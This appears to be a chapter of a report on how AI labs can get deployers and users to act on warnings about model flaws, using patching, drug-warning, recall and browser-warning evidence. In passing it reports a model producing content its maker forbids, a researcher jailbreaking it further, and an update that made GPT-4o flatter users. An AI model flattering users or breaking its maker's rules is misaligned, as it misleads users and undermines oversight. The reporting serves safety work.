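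The new subject line gives the source, the action and the hazard, so an engineer who reads nothing else can still protect patients. The notice now replaces "certain numerical content" with an example of a dose that anyone can picture. The example is alarming but accurate, and the instructions follow within a few lines.

Larkfield knew from its records that Dosebook had used the faulty version, so the second notice replaces "may have affected" with the project's name and dates. It also names a safe version, because without one some deployers might abandon Tern 4 altogether and others might assume that any recent version was fine.

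The revised notice replaces "Review their integrations" with four tasks and their deadlines, ordered to protect patients as soon as possible. Turning off uploads comes first because it may take minutes, while changing models may take days of testing. The line about prompts is there because deployers might otherwise try that fix, which doesn't work. A sample wildfire warning in PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* similarly includes both the road drivers should use and one that fire has blocked.

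Larkfield has removed the draft's claim of "no evidence" of harm, because it hadn't looked for any. The notice now includes the test results and an instruction that applies whatever the true number turns out to be. Larkfield has also cut the praise for its engineers and a sign-in link like those in phishing emails.

Patients need a different notice, and it should come from Dosebook, because most of them have never heard of Larkfield:

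> **Dosebook: check your medicine before your next dose**
>
> Between 10 March and 6 July, Dosebook misread some numbers in PDFs. It could show 2,5 mg as 25 mg. You uploaded 3 PDFs in that time.
>
> Before your next dose, compare the amount in Dosebook with the label from your pharmacy. If they differ, or you have no label, call your pharmacist before you take it.
>
> If you have already taken too much, call your doctor or the emergency number now, even if you feel well.
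>
> We don't know which PDFs Dosebook misread, so please check all 3. To see them, open Dosebook and tap Notices. The error came from Tern 4, the AI model that Dosebook uses.

The instructions no longer include version numbers or model names, because patients can't change either. The deadline is now each patient's next dose. Patients can check against the pharmacy label, which didn't pass through the model. Tern 4 appears only at the end, so that someone who hears about the flaw on the news can connect it with Dosebook.

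Larkfield could test both notices in half an hour by asking a few people who had nothing to do with the repair to read them and say what they would do next. If two readers give different answers, the guidance needs another draft.

Once the danger has passed, people also need to know that they can stop taking precautions. Sutton describes an alert in Portland, Oregon, which announced that officials had cancelled a bomb threat message and lifted the order to shelter. A better version explained that officials had contained the threat, the area was safe and people could return. In experiments that Sutton summarises, people who received complete messages like this searched less for more information and found it easier to decide what to do. Larkfield's last notice to Dosebook should therefore confirm that tern-4-0310 is off and that uploads are safe on the new version, and repeat that the numbers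 stored before 6 July still need checking.

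## Getting deployers to act

Suppose an engineer at Dosebook, the invented medicine app, has read the lab's notice, found it in the console and believed it, but PDF uploads are still on. Turning them off takes minutes, but the engineer may need permission from a product manager who has promised the feature to a pharmacy chain, and the manager may want to ask a lawyer first. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployers, half of those that believed the warning didn't act on it.

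### Why organisations wait

Some of the most detailed evidence on these delays comes from healthcare. For *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), Nesara Dissanayake and colleagues studied 132 late patching tasks over four years at two healthcare organisations and observed the meetings where eight teams discussed patches. The most prominent cause of delay was coordination between the people involved, though technical problems with the patches also contributed. The study covered only late tasks, so it can't show how often patching is late.

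Responsibility for an AI product can easily be split between teams. The security team gets the lab's warning, a platform team manages the account with the lab, and a product team owns the feature. Any of them can object to a change, but perhaps nobody has the authority to order one after working hours. A deployer can fix this in advance by naming, for each AI feature, one person and a deputy who may switch it off without asking anyone.

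Changing models can also break a product. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the page that lists when the company's models retire, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards reject any request that changes the "temperature" from its default. This setting controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, and some developers used to set it low to get more consistent answers. If one of them switches from Claude Opus 4.6 to a newer model because of a flaw, and changes only the model's name, every request could fail.

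That error is obvious, but a new model may also run without errors and summarise a patient's notes slightly differently. Someone then has to read a few hundred summaries to find out whether the difference matters. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice of an ordinary model retirement and advises them to test well before the date, but an urgent flaw may leave them two days for the same testing.

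Some deployers can't change models whenever they like. A bank may require its supplier to give a month's notice of any change, or require its own staff to validate each model before use. These rules exist because earlier changes went wrong, but they may have no exception for a model that is already doing harm.

The deployer may also not be the one a flaw harms. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared disputes over cash-machine withdrawals in the United States and Britain. American banks had to refund the customer unless they could prove the customer was wrong, while British banks generally left the customer to prove the bank was wrong. Anderson argued that British banks became careless as a result and suffered more fraud. Similarly, if a chatbot gives a customer bad advice, most of the harm falls on the customer, while the deployer bears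 the whole cost of switching the chatbot off.

Even a conscientious company has a backlog of flaws to fix. In November 2026 the security firm Alt Security said it had privately reported dozens of flaws in software that connects AI assistants to other systems, and that many still had no fix. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes Noa Hen, a founder of Alt Security, as saying that businesses "can't fix it all". Hen expected corporate systems to need another three to five years to become resilient, because large companies have so much old technology to replace. Alt Security sells help with this problem, but the repair figures support Hen's complaint.

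### How fast organisations repair known flaws

The US agency CISA keeps a public catalogue of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The attacks are real, so the catalogue is a good test of how organisations respond to credible warnings.

In its yearly study of data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the catalogued flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, CyberScoop reported. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. The study covered more than 13,000 organisations and used data from the security company Qualys, which has contributed over a billion repair records across four editions (Abbasi, 2026, *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*).

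The 43-day median for full patching uses a strict standard, since a company that has patched 99 of its 100 servers hasn't finished. But it still understates how long repairs take. If organisations completed only 26% of repairs, the median can describe only those, and the rest took longer or never happened. Attackers have taken advantage of these delays. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reported that exploiting flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the study's 19 years.

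Log4Shell, a flaw in the logging software Log4j, shows how deployers respond to a warning over a longer period. Few warnings have had more publicity. Ten days after the flaw was disclosed in December 2021, the security company Wiz and the consultancy EY reported that organisations had patched an average of 45% of their vulnerable cloud resources. By October 2022, the security company Tenable found the flaw on 2.5% of the machines and other assets it checked, down from about 10% the previous December, but 72% of organisations still had it somewhere. Some had fixed it and then reintroduced it, for instance by installing new software that contained an old copy of Log4j. Two years after the disclosure, Veracode found that 2.8% of the applications it scanned still used a version with the original flaw.

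The companies measured different things, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a well-publicised warning gets about half the work done in two weeks and that some of the rest stays undone for years. The work also takes a lot of staff time. The US Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2022 that one government department had spent 33,000 hours on Log4Shell, or about 16 people working for a year.

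#### Three notices about LiteLLM

LiteLLM, a gateway that many organisations use to reach AI models, is a case much closer to model flaws. On 13 October 2026, the security firm Check Point described two flaws that let anyone with an account take over the gateway. Palmer (2026), in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*, reported that versions 1.83.9 and later contained the fixes. Check Point also advised companies to remove unneeded accounts, and to replace their keys if they saw any sign of a break-in. Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported that people download LiteLLM 97 million times a month, but nobody seems to have published how many deployers installed the fix.

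The best available clue comes from a scan that Wiz ran before those flaws became public. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways open to the internet, 9.6% either accepted the default master key or required no login. The operators of these gateways, about 295 in all, had skipped the most basic step in setting up the software, so they are unlikely to patch it quickly.

Deployers that did respond got conflicting advice. The advice on 13 October was to update. On 21 October, version 1.107.0 turned out to be the compromised release that stole credentials, and it had come through LiteLLM's own release pipeline, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). It carried the "latest" label, so companies that updated automatically could have received it first. The security firm SlowMist then recommended staying on version 1.106.2, according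 to EconoTimes' *SlowMist Warns LiteLLM 1.107.0 May Expose Cloud and AI Credentials* (2026). On 6 December, OffSeq's *Threat Radar* (2026) listed another critical flaw, which lets outsiders read files without logging in. It affects 1.106 releases before 1.106.5, including the one SlowMist had recommended.

Each piece of advice was reasonable when given, but a deployer that followed SlowMist's advice and then stopped paying attention ended up exposed. A lab that tells deployers to stay on a particular version should also give a date when it will review that advice.

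### Letters to doctors

Medicine has the closest parallel to a lab warning its deployers. A drug company, usually with a regulator's approval, writes to doctors about a newly discovered danger of one of its drugs. The doctors understand the letter, have a duty to their patients and know that a mistake could kill someone. But they still have to change a habit, and the patient bears most of the risk if they don't.

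Cisapride, a heartburn drug, could cause fatal heart rhythms in patients with certain illnesses or on certain other medicines. In June 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strengthened the drug's label, and the manufacturer sent letters to doctors. *Contraindicated Use of Cisapride* (Smalley et al., 2000) examined prescriptions at three sites. The share of cisapride patients who should not have been taking the drug was 26%, 30% and 60% in the year before the warning, and 24%, 28% and 58% in the year after it.

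Doctors responded slightly better to a warning that asked them to do an extra task. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, could destroy the liver, and the FDA repeatedly strengthened its advice to test patients' liver enzymes. David Graham and colleagues (2001) found that the share of patients tested before they started the drug rose from 15% to 45% after four rounds of warnings. But fewer than 5% had all the recommended tests by their third month. Both drugs left the US market in 2000, which ended the unsafe prescribing that the letters had failed to stop.

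These may be unusually bad cases. *Impact of Safety-Related Regulatory Action on Clinical Practice* (2012), by Sigrid Piening and colleagues, reviewed 50 articles and concluded that warnings can have some effect. The conclusion is tentative because most of the evidence concerned a handful of drugs and many of the studies were poorly designed. Stacie Dusetzina and colleagues, who reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings the same year, found that some had a strong and immediate effect while many had a delayed effect or none. Advice to monitor patients more closely rarely produced a lasting increase in monitoring. Warnings about one group of patients also led doctors to prescribe less to other groups.

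Later work is a little more encouraging. Charlotte Weatherburn and colleagues (2020) pooled British studies and found significant changes in prescribing after warnings. Richard Morrow and colleagues (2022) used a stricter method, comparing countries that issued a warning about a drug with countries that did not, and found that use of the drug fell by about 6% on average.

The main lesson for a lab is to avoid asking deployers for a permanent new habit. "Check every dose the model reads" resembles the advice to test livers every month, and deployers will probably follow it for only a few weeks. "Change the model name by Thursday" is a single task that they can finish. A warning can also spill over to harmless features. A hospital that reads about misread doses may switch off one that staff rely on.

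#### Recalled devices

Recalling a medical device also resembles warning deployers about a model flaw because the maker has to find each affected product. In a 2011 report on FDA recalls, the US Government Accountability Office found that companies often couldn't correct or remove every device, even in the most dangerous cases, partly because they couldn't locate the devices or their users.

In June 2021 Philips recalled millions of breathing machines because the foam inside could break down into particles that patients might inhale. It told people who used the machines for sleep apnoea to stop and talk to their doctor, but it told people who depended on a ventilator to stay alive not to stop until they had done so, because losing the machine was more dangerous than the foam. Nine months later, the FDA ordered Philips to notify people again because the company's efforts had been inadequate.

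Installing a fix can itself be risky. In August 2017 the FDA approved a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers that a hacker within radio range could in theory have reprogrammed. Each patient had to visit a clinic for the update, which took about three minutes. The manufacturer's past experience suggested that 0.003% of the devices, or about 14 pacemakers, would stop working completely. Nobody had reported an attack. The FDA told doctors to discuss the update with each patient, and a doctor could reasonably put it off for a frail patient. A lab that sees slow progress should ask deployers why before assuming they are ignoring the notice.

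### From advice to withdrawal

A lab that hosts its model can restrict its use directly instead of relying on deployers to follow advice. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) wrote that if a model proved dangerous after release, a lab could block particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. They recommended preparing these measures in advance, agreeing fallbacks with customers and writing the measures into contracts, so that no one could later object that the lab had no right to use them. In one scenario, a lab limits everyone's requests except those of approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. They also expected labs to hesitate for fear of lawsuits, lost income and competitors that kept their own models running.

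Labs have since used most of these measures. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to vetted users, filters block dangerous requests, and the Fable 5 suspension showed that a lab can shut a model down within hours. Labs are less well prepared, however. Guidelight AI Standards graded five labs on their published plans for containing a model that acts against its maker, and the best, OpenAI, scored 3 out of 5. Scott's *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* also describes how several security researchers outside the United States and Europe suddenly lost access to an OpenAI model. OpenAI blamed a technical error and asked them to verify themselves again. A hospital that lost access through a similar error would need a person it could contact for help.

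For a flaw that deployers have to deal with, a lab's options run roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Option | If the deployer does nothing | Main danger to a hospital or bank |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The flaw stays | Patients or customers remain exposed |
| Set a deadline | The flaw stays until the date | Staff rush the tests in the last few days |
| Change the default | It is protected, unless it chose its own setting | Something it relied on without knowing changes |
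| Limit a feature | It is protected, but loses the feature | Staff have to do that task by hand |
| Redirect requests to another model | It gets another model's answers | It depends on a model that nobody there has tested |
| Withdraw the version | Its product stops working | Everything that depends on the model stops at once |

#### Deadlines and defaults

Deadlines seem to help. CISA sets a date by which US federal agencies must fix each flaw in its catalogue, but the date is only a recommendation for other organisations. Bitsight, a security ratings company, reported in 2024 that federal agencies were 56% more likely than other organisations to meet the date. The two groups also differ in other ways, so the deadline may not explain the whole gap. Many agencies were late too.

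A deadline is more convincing if something happens when it passes. Before the software site GitHub ended an old way of logging in to its API, it used "brownouts", switching the method off for a few hours on announced dates and then back on. Companies that had ignored the warning emails saw their software fail while they still had time to repair it. A lab could do the same with a faulty model version, though it should let hospitals choose when their access is interrupted.

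Changing a default protects deployers who never chose a setting. Some LiteLLM gateways had no login because the software used to treat every visitor as an administrator until someone set up authentication. Shriki reported that the developers have now fixed this. The new default reaches a self-run gateway only when its owner updates the software, whereas a lab can change a default on its own servers for everyone the same day. The lab should still tell deployers, because a bank that depended on the old behaviour could otherwise spend hours looking for a bug in its own code.

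#### Quarantine

Internet providers have tested a stronger measure, restricting customers' internet access. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Orçun Çetin and colleagues worked with a Dutch provider whose customers had cameras, routers and other devices infected with Mirai, malware that uses them in attacks. The provider randomly assigned 220 customers to three groups. It quarantined the first group, so that their browsers showed a page about the infection and could reach little else. It emailed the second group and sent the third no warning. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers had removed the infection. The email had no measurable effect. In the third group and among unwarned customers on two other networks, 58% to 74% of infections disappeared anyway, partly because restarting a device removes Mirai.

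A second study that year, *Tell Me You Fixed It*, followed 1,688 customers whose equipment was not infected but had a weakness that attackers could use against others, a problem more like a model flaw. Of the customers the provider quarantined, 87% fixed the weakness, compared with 76% of those who only got an email and just over half of those who heard nothing. The quarantined customers weren't simply forced to comply, since they could release themselves with a click, so the interruption seems to have made them deal with the problem.

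A lab could copy this by pausing a deployer's access to the faulty version and returning an error that points to the notice. Someone at the deployer could then sign in to the console, confirm that they had read the notice and restore access for a week. Companies often have no one willing to make that decision, and the pause would force them to find someone. The experiments involved households, though, for which losing the internet for an evening is an annoyance. A hospital that loses a triage tool at night may not have enough nurses to replace it. The lab should phone customers like this before pausing their access.

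#### What a sudden change can break

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows machines had already crashed. Researchers monitoring the networks of 2,232 US hospitals detected disruption at 759. The British bank TSB had similar trouble with a change it planned itself, when it moved its customers to a new computer system over a weekend in April 2018. Up to 1.9 million people were locked out of their accounts, and the bank didn't return to normal until December.

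A lab can compare this kind of damage with the harm done by waiting. Let h be the harm the flaw does each day at one deployer, d the number of days the deployer needs to prepare, and S the extra damage if the change comes without preparation. The lab should act at once if

h × d > S

Suppose a hospital needs 10 days to test a replacement model, and switching sooner would cost it $100,000 in cancelled appointments and overtime. If the flaw does $2,000 of harm a day, waiting costs $20,000, so it is better to wait. If the flaw does $15,000 of harm a day, waiting costs $150,000, and the lab should withdraw the flawed model now. A games company with the same flaw might lose only $5,000 from a sudden switch, so the lab should switch the company at once at either level of harm.

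Restricting the model is often cheaper than either waiting or withdrawing it. If the flaw affects only PDF uploads, turning those off might cost the hospital $10,000 and remove nearly all the harm. That is better than waiting, even if waiting costs $2,000 a day. A lab should therefore look for the narrowest restriction that stops the harm before it considers withdrawing the model.

Redirecting requests to another model seems gentler than withdrawal because the product keeps running. OpenAI began sending some sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a different model in September 2025, and Anthropic does the same when Fable 5's filter blocks a request. Redirecting works well for a chatbot that people talk to directly, but it can cause problems for deployers. The replacement might reject a temperature setting the original model accepted, or return answers in a slightly different format. A bank that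 spent three months validating one model would be using another it had never examined. The lab should mark every redirected answer so that the deployer's software can reject it.

Withdrawal is safest when the lab can restore a version that people were using a few days earlier. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. Even this rollback took about a day, because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems. Withdrawing a model that deployers have used for a year is much harder, because their products may no longer work with any earlier version.

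### Older versions left in service

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Anthropic's rules forbid sexually explicit content, but the model produced it in response to all 10 direct requests, according to Scott. A researcher then used a longer conversation to push it further, reported this to Anthropic and got only automated replies. Opus 4.6 still received a reported 1.17 million API requests on one day in August, although newer models were available by then. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services also offered it.

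Explicit text is embarrassing for most deployers and a serious problem for a few, such as a company that makes homework apps. On its own, it wouldn't justify withdrawing the model from everyone else. Anthropic could have added a filter, or written to deployers whose products are meant for children. If the model produced instructions for a weapon instead, the case for withdrawing it would be far stronger.

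Deployers would have learned little about the problem from the model's official status. As of December 2026, Anthropic lists Opus 4.6 as "Active", which it defines as fully supported and recommended for use, and promises to keep it until at least 5 February 2027. The model's own page labels it "Active (legacy)", which means it no longer receives updates. Neither label covers flaws, so a deployer could follow the lifecycle page and never find out that a newer model had fixed something. Deployers could find this out if the page listed known flaws next to the retirement dates.

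Retiring a model eventually takes its flaws out of use, and labs already have a financial reason to retire models. Anthropic says that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. But retirement dates depend on cost and demand rather than danger. Amazon Bedrock and one of the two ways of getting Claude through Google also set their own dates, so a model may still be on sale there after Anthropic has retired it. A lab therefore needs its cloud partners to agree in advance to withdraw a flawed version on the same day it does.

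Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer loses almost all of the listed options. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their proposal because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The developer can still advise people to stop using the model, and can put a corrected file at the usual download address so that new users get it by default. Companies that host the model for others can still limit, redirect or withdraw access. But anyone running a private copy can choose whether to stop using it or switch to the corrected version.

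Some people will download the faulty version after the warning. In the year after Log4Shell, Sonatype, which runs the main public library of Java software, reported that around a third of Log4j downloads were still of vulnerable versions, although safe ones were available in the same place. Many of these downloads were probably automatic, because somebody had never updated the version number in a settings file. A model's developer can remove the faulty file so that these downloads fail and someone has to investigate, but that would also break products that depend on the file, and other sites may still have copies.

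### Counting who has finished

A lab that hosts its model can see whether its warning worked. The completion rate is the share of affected deployers, users or products for which the remedy has been carried out. Counting deployers is the simplest way to measure this rate but can be badly misleading.

Suppose 1,000 deployers were sending 10 million requests a day to a faulty version. A week after the notice, 900 have switched, which gives a completion rate of 90%. But the other 100 include the biggest customers and send 6 million of the 10 million requests. Measured by traffic, completion is

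1 − (requests the faulty version gets now ÷ requests it got before the notice) = 1 − (6 million ÷ 10 million) = 40%

The remaining deployers send an average of 60,000 requests a day each, more than 13 times as many as those that have switched. If ten of them account for 5 million requests a day, ten phone calls could do more good than another email to everyone. Once those ten switch, completion rises only from 90% to 91% by count, but from 40% to 90% by traffic.

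The lab has to compare the faulty version's traffic with its traffic before the notice, not with the lab's total traffic today. If new customers send 20 million requests a day to the corrected model, the faulty version's share of all requests could fall from 60% to 20%. A chart of that share would appear to show rapid progress even though no more existing customers had switched.

Traffic also doesn't measure harm, since a game may send a million harmless requests while a clinic sends 50 that include doses. For a flaw like Dosebook's, the lab should count only requests that contain PDFs, and list medical deployers separately however small they are. It also needs figures from each cloud provider, since it may not see that traffic itself. Deployers can check their own usage too. Anthropic, for example, lets customers download a record of their usage by model and API key, which can reveal a forgotten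 program that still calls the old version.

A lab can't tell from traffic records whether a deployer has rechecked the answers it stored before the fix. To find out, the lab could borrow the "effectiveness checks" used in FDA recalls, in which companies contact customers who received a product and ask what they have done. In the most serious recalls a company contacts every customer, and in milder ones it may contact a sample of 10% or 2%. A lab with 40 medical deployers can phone every one and ask how many of the stored doses they have compared with the originals. The answer needs to be a count, such as "3,100 of 4,000", rather than a general assurance that the deployer has dealt with the problem.

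## Getting end users to act

Dosebook can correct its app, but a patient who wrote down the wrong dose in May could still be taking it in July. Only the patient, or someone looking after them, can compare that dose with the pharmacy label.

End users have fewer options than deployers. They can stop relying on one kind of answer, such as advice on drug doses, and keep using the product for everything else. They can recheck answers they have already acted on. They can take away an agent's access to their email or files, or update an app on their phone. If a chatbot has encouraged them to do something dangerous, they can talk to a doctor, a crisis line or someone they trust.

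Some of the steps users need to take after a warning are more work than they seem. Deleting an agent's app often doesn't end its access to an email account, because the email provider keeps its own record of the permission. The user has to remove the agent on the provider's page of connected apps, and then change any password they gave it. Someone who asked a chatbot three questions about medicines can recheck the answers in minutes. Rechecking can take weeks for someone who has used it every day for six months to run a small business, and they may not know where to start. A lab can help by listing the conversations that the flaw may have affected.

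A notice is pointless if users can't do anything about the flaw, as with most jailbreaks that a lab has already blocked on its servers. Asking users to be careful with medical answers is hardly better, because they can't tell when they have been careful enough. Before sending a notice, a lab can ask whether users could complete the requested action the same day and know they had completed it.

### Warnings on the screen

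Some of the best evidence on warnings inside software comes from web browsers, because browser makers can count users' clicks. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports what people did after 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. The table shows how often they clicked past each kind of warning.

| What the warning was about | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| A site that may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
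| A site that may trick people into giving up passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| A connection that may not be private | 33.0% | 70.2% |

In real use, most people heeded each kind of browser warning except Chrome's connection warning. Earlier laboratory studies had suggested that people ignore most browser warnings, but in one of them, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced their decision.

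Badly configured websites set off many false connection warnings in Chrome, whereas the warnings about malicious software were nearly always right. Chrome also did not save users' decisions, so someone who visited the same faulty site nine times had to dismiss nine warnings. Firefox could save the first decision, so its figures left out the later visits. Some of the gap between the browsers' figures therefore comes from this difference in counting.

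People are also less predictable when a warning concerns something they know. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that Chrome users consistently heeded warnings about malicious software on sites they had never visited, but often ignored them on sites they had visited before. A chatbot someone uses every day is much more like a familiar site, so a lab can't assume that users will believe a warning just because the lab sent it.

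#### Obeying without understanding

In 2014 Google tried to make Chrome's connection warning easier to understand. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues removed the technical terms and gave examples of what an attacker might steal (*Improving SSL Warnings*). They also made the button for leaving the site bright blue and moved the link for carrying on behind a plain button marked "Advanced".

Google randomly assigned some users of test versions of Chrome to see different combinations of wording and design for a browser warning. With the old warning, people left the site 30.9% of the time. The new wording raised this to only 32.1% in the old design, but to 58.3% in the new design. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share of people who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later.

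Understanding improved much less. In a separate survey, people saw one of the warnings and chose what might happen if they ignored it while checking email. The right answer was that a hacker might read their email, and the wrong one was that their computer might get malicious software. Of those who saw the new wording, 49.2% chose correctly, compared with 37.7% for the old wording. Random guessing between the two answers would be right about 50% of the time.

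Design can protect people who don't understand the danger if the safe choice is a single click. A lab that finds a flaw in how its agent handles email could show a large "Disconnect email" button and a smaller link for keeping the connection. The link should still be easy to find, since Felt and colleagues worried that some people would miss the similar link in a browser warning and switch browsers. Some tasks, such as rechecking six months of tax advice, can't be done with a button, so users need to understand what went wrong.

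#### Warnings that leave work to the user

Changing a password is closer to the work that many model flaws would require. In February 2019 Google released Password Checkup, an add-on for Chrome that warned people when they signed in with a username and password that had appeared in a data breach. About 668,000 people installed it in the first month, and it found 316,531 exposed logins. People changed the password in 26% of these cases, told the add-on to ignore the problem in another 26%, and did neither that month in the remaining 48% or so.

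This is a poor response from people who had chosen to install a security tool, and it is less than half the rate at which Chrome users heeded the redesigned connection warning. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some people may have changed their passwords after the month ended. But the difference in effort probably explains much of the gap. People only have to leave the page to heed a connection warning, whereas to replace an exposed password they had to find the right settings page, which is in a different place on every site, and think of a new password. When people did change their passwords, 94% of the new ones were at least as strong as the old ones.

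A lab can help users find the right setting by linking each instruction directly to it. If the lab can't link to another company's settings page, it can show a picture of what to look for there.

#### Getting used to warnings

People stop noticing something they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains and tracked their eyes as they looked at warnings over five working days. Attention declined with repetition and recovered at least partly overnight. In a second experiment, over three weeks, people installing phone apps heeded permission warnings less and less, but the decline was much smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing.

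Browser makers can reduce repeat warnings by storing a user's decision to dismiss one, but then one careless click leaves that user exposed for longer. In an experiment with 1.6 million Chrome warnings, Google tested several lengths of time for storing the decision, and the length substantially affected how often people heeded the warnings.

Habituation only partly explains why people ignore warnings. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* asked more than 6,000 people why they had heeded or ignored a warning they had just seen. Their reasons varied with the situation, and no single cause dominated. Some people ignore a warning because they have a good reason to trust the site.

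The same uncertainty applies to coding agents, which ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93% of these requests. Users may have stopped reading the requests, or nearly all of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic also found that new users let the agent work without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to watch it work instead of approving each step. A person who works this way may never see a warning that the lab places inside a permission request.

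### Experiments with chatbots

ChatGPT has long shown an on-screen reminder that it can make mistakes. Chatbots also used to add their own disclaimers to many medical answers, but in tests by Sonali Sharma and colleagues (2025), the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 models to just under 1% for 2025 models.

It isn't clear how much warning people about a chatbot's mistakes also makes them distrust its correct answers. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Mahjabin Nahar and colleagues showed 419 people true and false chatbot answers. A warning that the answers might be inaccurate made people better at spotting the false ones, without significantly reducing their belief in the true ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson had 400 people answer hard logic and estimation questions, see a chatbot's advice and then answer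 again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw uncertain passages highlighted, and others had to work out the chatbot's answer from its reasoning. These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at judging when to follow the chatbot.

The difference may arise because Nahar's participants only had to rate the answers, while Bo's had to make decisions on questions they found difficult. A reminder that the chatbot may be wrong is of little help to someone who can't solve the logic puzzle themselves.

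Giving people something to check may work better. Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot supplied sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation on its own made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. These results favour notices that point users to an independent check, as Dosebook's does when it sends patients to the pharmacy label.

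A notice about past answers also has to undo a belief that someone already holds. In Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), participants watched a fake video of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. The video still influenced many participants' judgments of the person's guilt, even when they had read and believed a warning that it was fake. Someone who learns that a chatbot's diagnosis was wrong could similarly go on worrying about the disease. A notice that gives the correct answer, where the lab knows it, may help more than one that only withdraws the old answer.

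None of these experiments tested a notice about a newly found flaw in a model that people were already using. Participants saw general reminders or warnings about one item, usually at the moment they needed them, and did not have months of past answers to search. A lab could test this during its next minor incident by randomly giving users one of two versions of the notice and counting how many in each group finish the requested task.

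### What car and product recalls add

A warning on a screen reaches people who are already using the software, whereas a carmaker issuing a recall has to persuade owners to take time off work and drive to a garage. The repair is free, but about a third of recalled vehicles in the United States don't get it. *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026), a report to Congress by the federal road-safety agency NHTSA, gives an average completion rate of 65.8% for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022.

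Completion rates vary widely around the average. Owners of vehicles up to three years old complete about 87% of recalls, partly because they still go back to the dealer for servicing. Older cars have often changed hands, and the carmaker may not know who owns them. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* includes individual recalls with completion rates from 0% to 100% after two years. The speed of repairs also varies. According to Auto Remarketing's *One automaker accounted for almost half of 2025’s recalled vehicles, report finds*, 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025 had been repaired by February 2026. That figure comes from Recall Masters, which sells recall services.

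#### Who sends the notice

Much of what NHTSA knows about improving these rates comes from the recall of Takata airbags, which could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. Many owners who had received notices thought the airbag might simply fail to inflate. Some had received several notices and couldn't remember any of them.

Owners responded much better when the message came from an organisation they already dealt with. Letters from state motor-vehicle departments produced two to three times the repair rate of the carmakers' notices alone. In Virginia, the toll-road operator emailed about 37,000 account holders whose cars still had the dangerous airbags, and the completion rate was eight to ten times that of other methods. Some owners had suspected the carmakers' letters were sales pitches or scams. The toll operator also had up-to-date contact details, so trust may explain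 only part of the improvement.

NHTSA says vehicle recalls lack research that could show what causes people to act. The Takata campaigns also had unusual publicity and government pressure, and carmakers often tried several methods at once. A lab can still send warnings through organizations that users already deal with, since a patient may ignore an email from Larkfield but open one from their pharmacy.

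#### Making the remedy easier

In a 2018 survey of owners affected by the Takata recall, 40% gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting the repair. Only half were willing to travel as far as ten miles. Completion rose significantly when carmakers sent mechanics to people's homes. In the survey, 41% of owners said a free loan car would make them keener to get the repair, but many didn't know that carmakers were already offering free rental cars and towing.

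Before notifying users of a model flaw, a lab should do as much of their task for them as possible. It could list the affected answers with corrected versions beside them, or offer a safe replacement for the feature it wants people to turn off. It should mention this help in the first few lines of the notice, because people who expect a long job may stop reading.

Compulsion gets even more people to act. Australia temporarily barred cars with unrepaired Takata airbags from registration, and carmakers completed 99.9% of that recall. A lab can force some remedies more gently by disconnecting a faulty agent from users' accounts and letting them reconnect it later, but it can't force anyone to recheck a dose. NHTSA warns that registration bans do the most harm to households with few other ways to travel, and cutting off an agent could similarly harm a disabled person who relies on it to order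 food.

#### Household products

Completion rates for toys, furniture and appliances are harder to interpret. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018) gives an overall rate of 65% for 865 recalls that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) closed between 2014 and 2016. That is almost the same as the rate for vehicles, but it includes products still held by manufacturers, distributors and shops.

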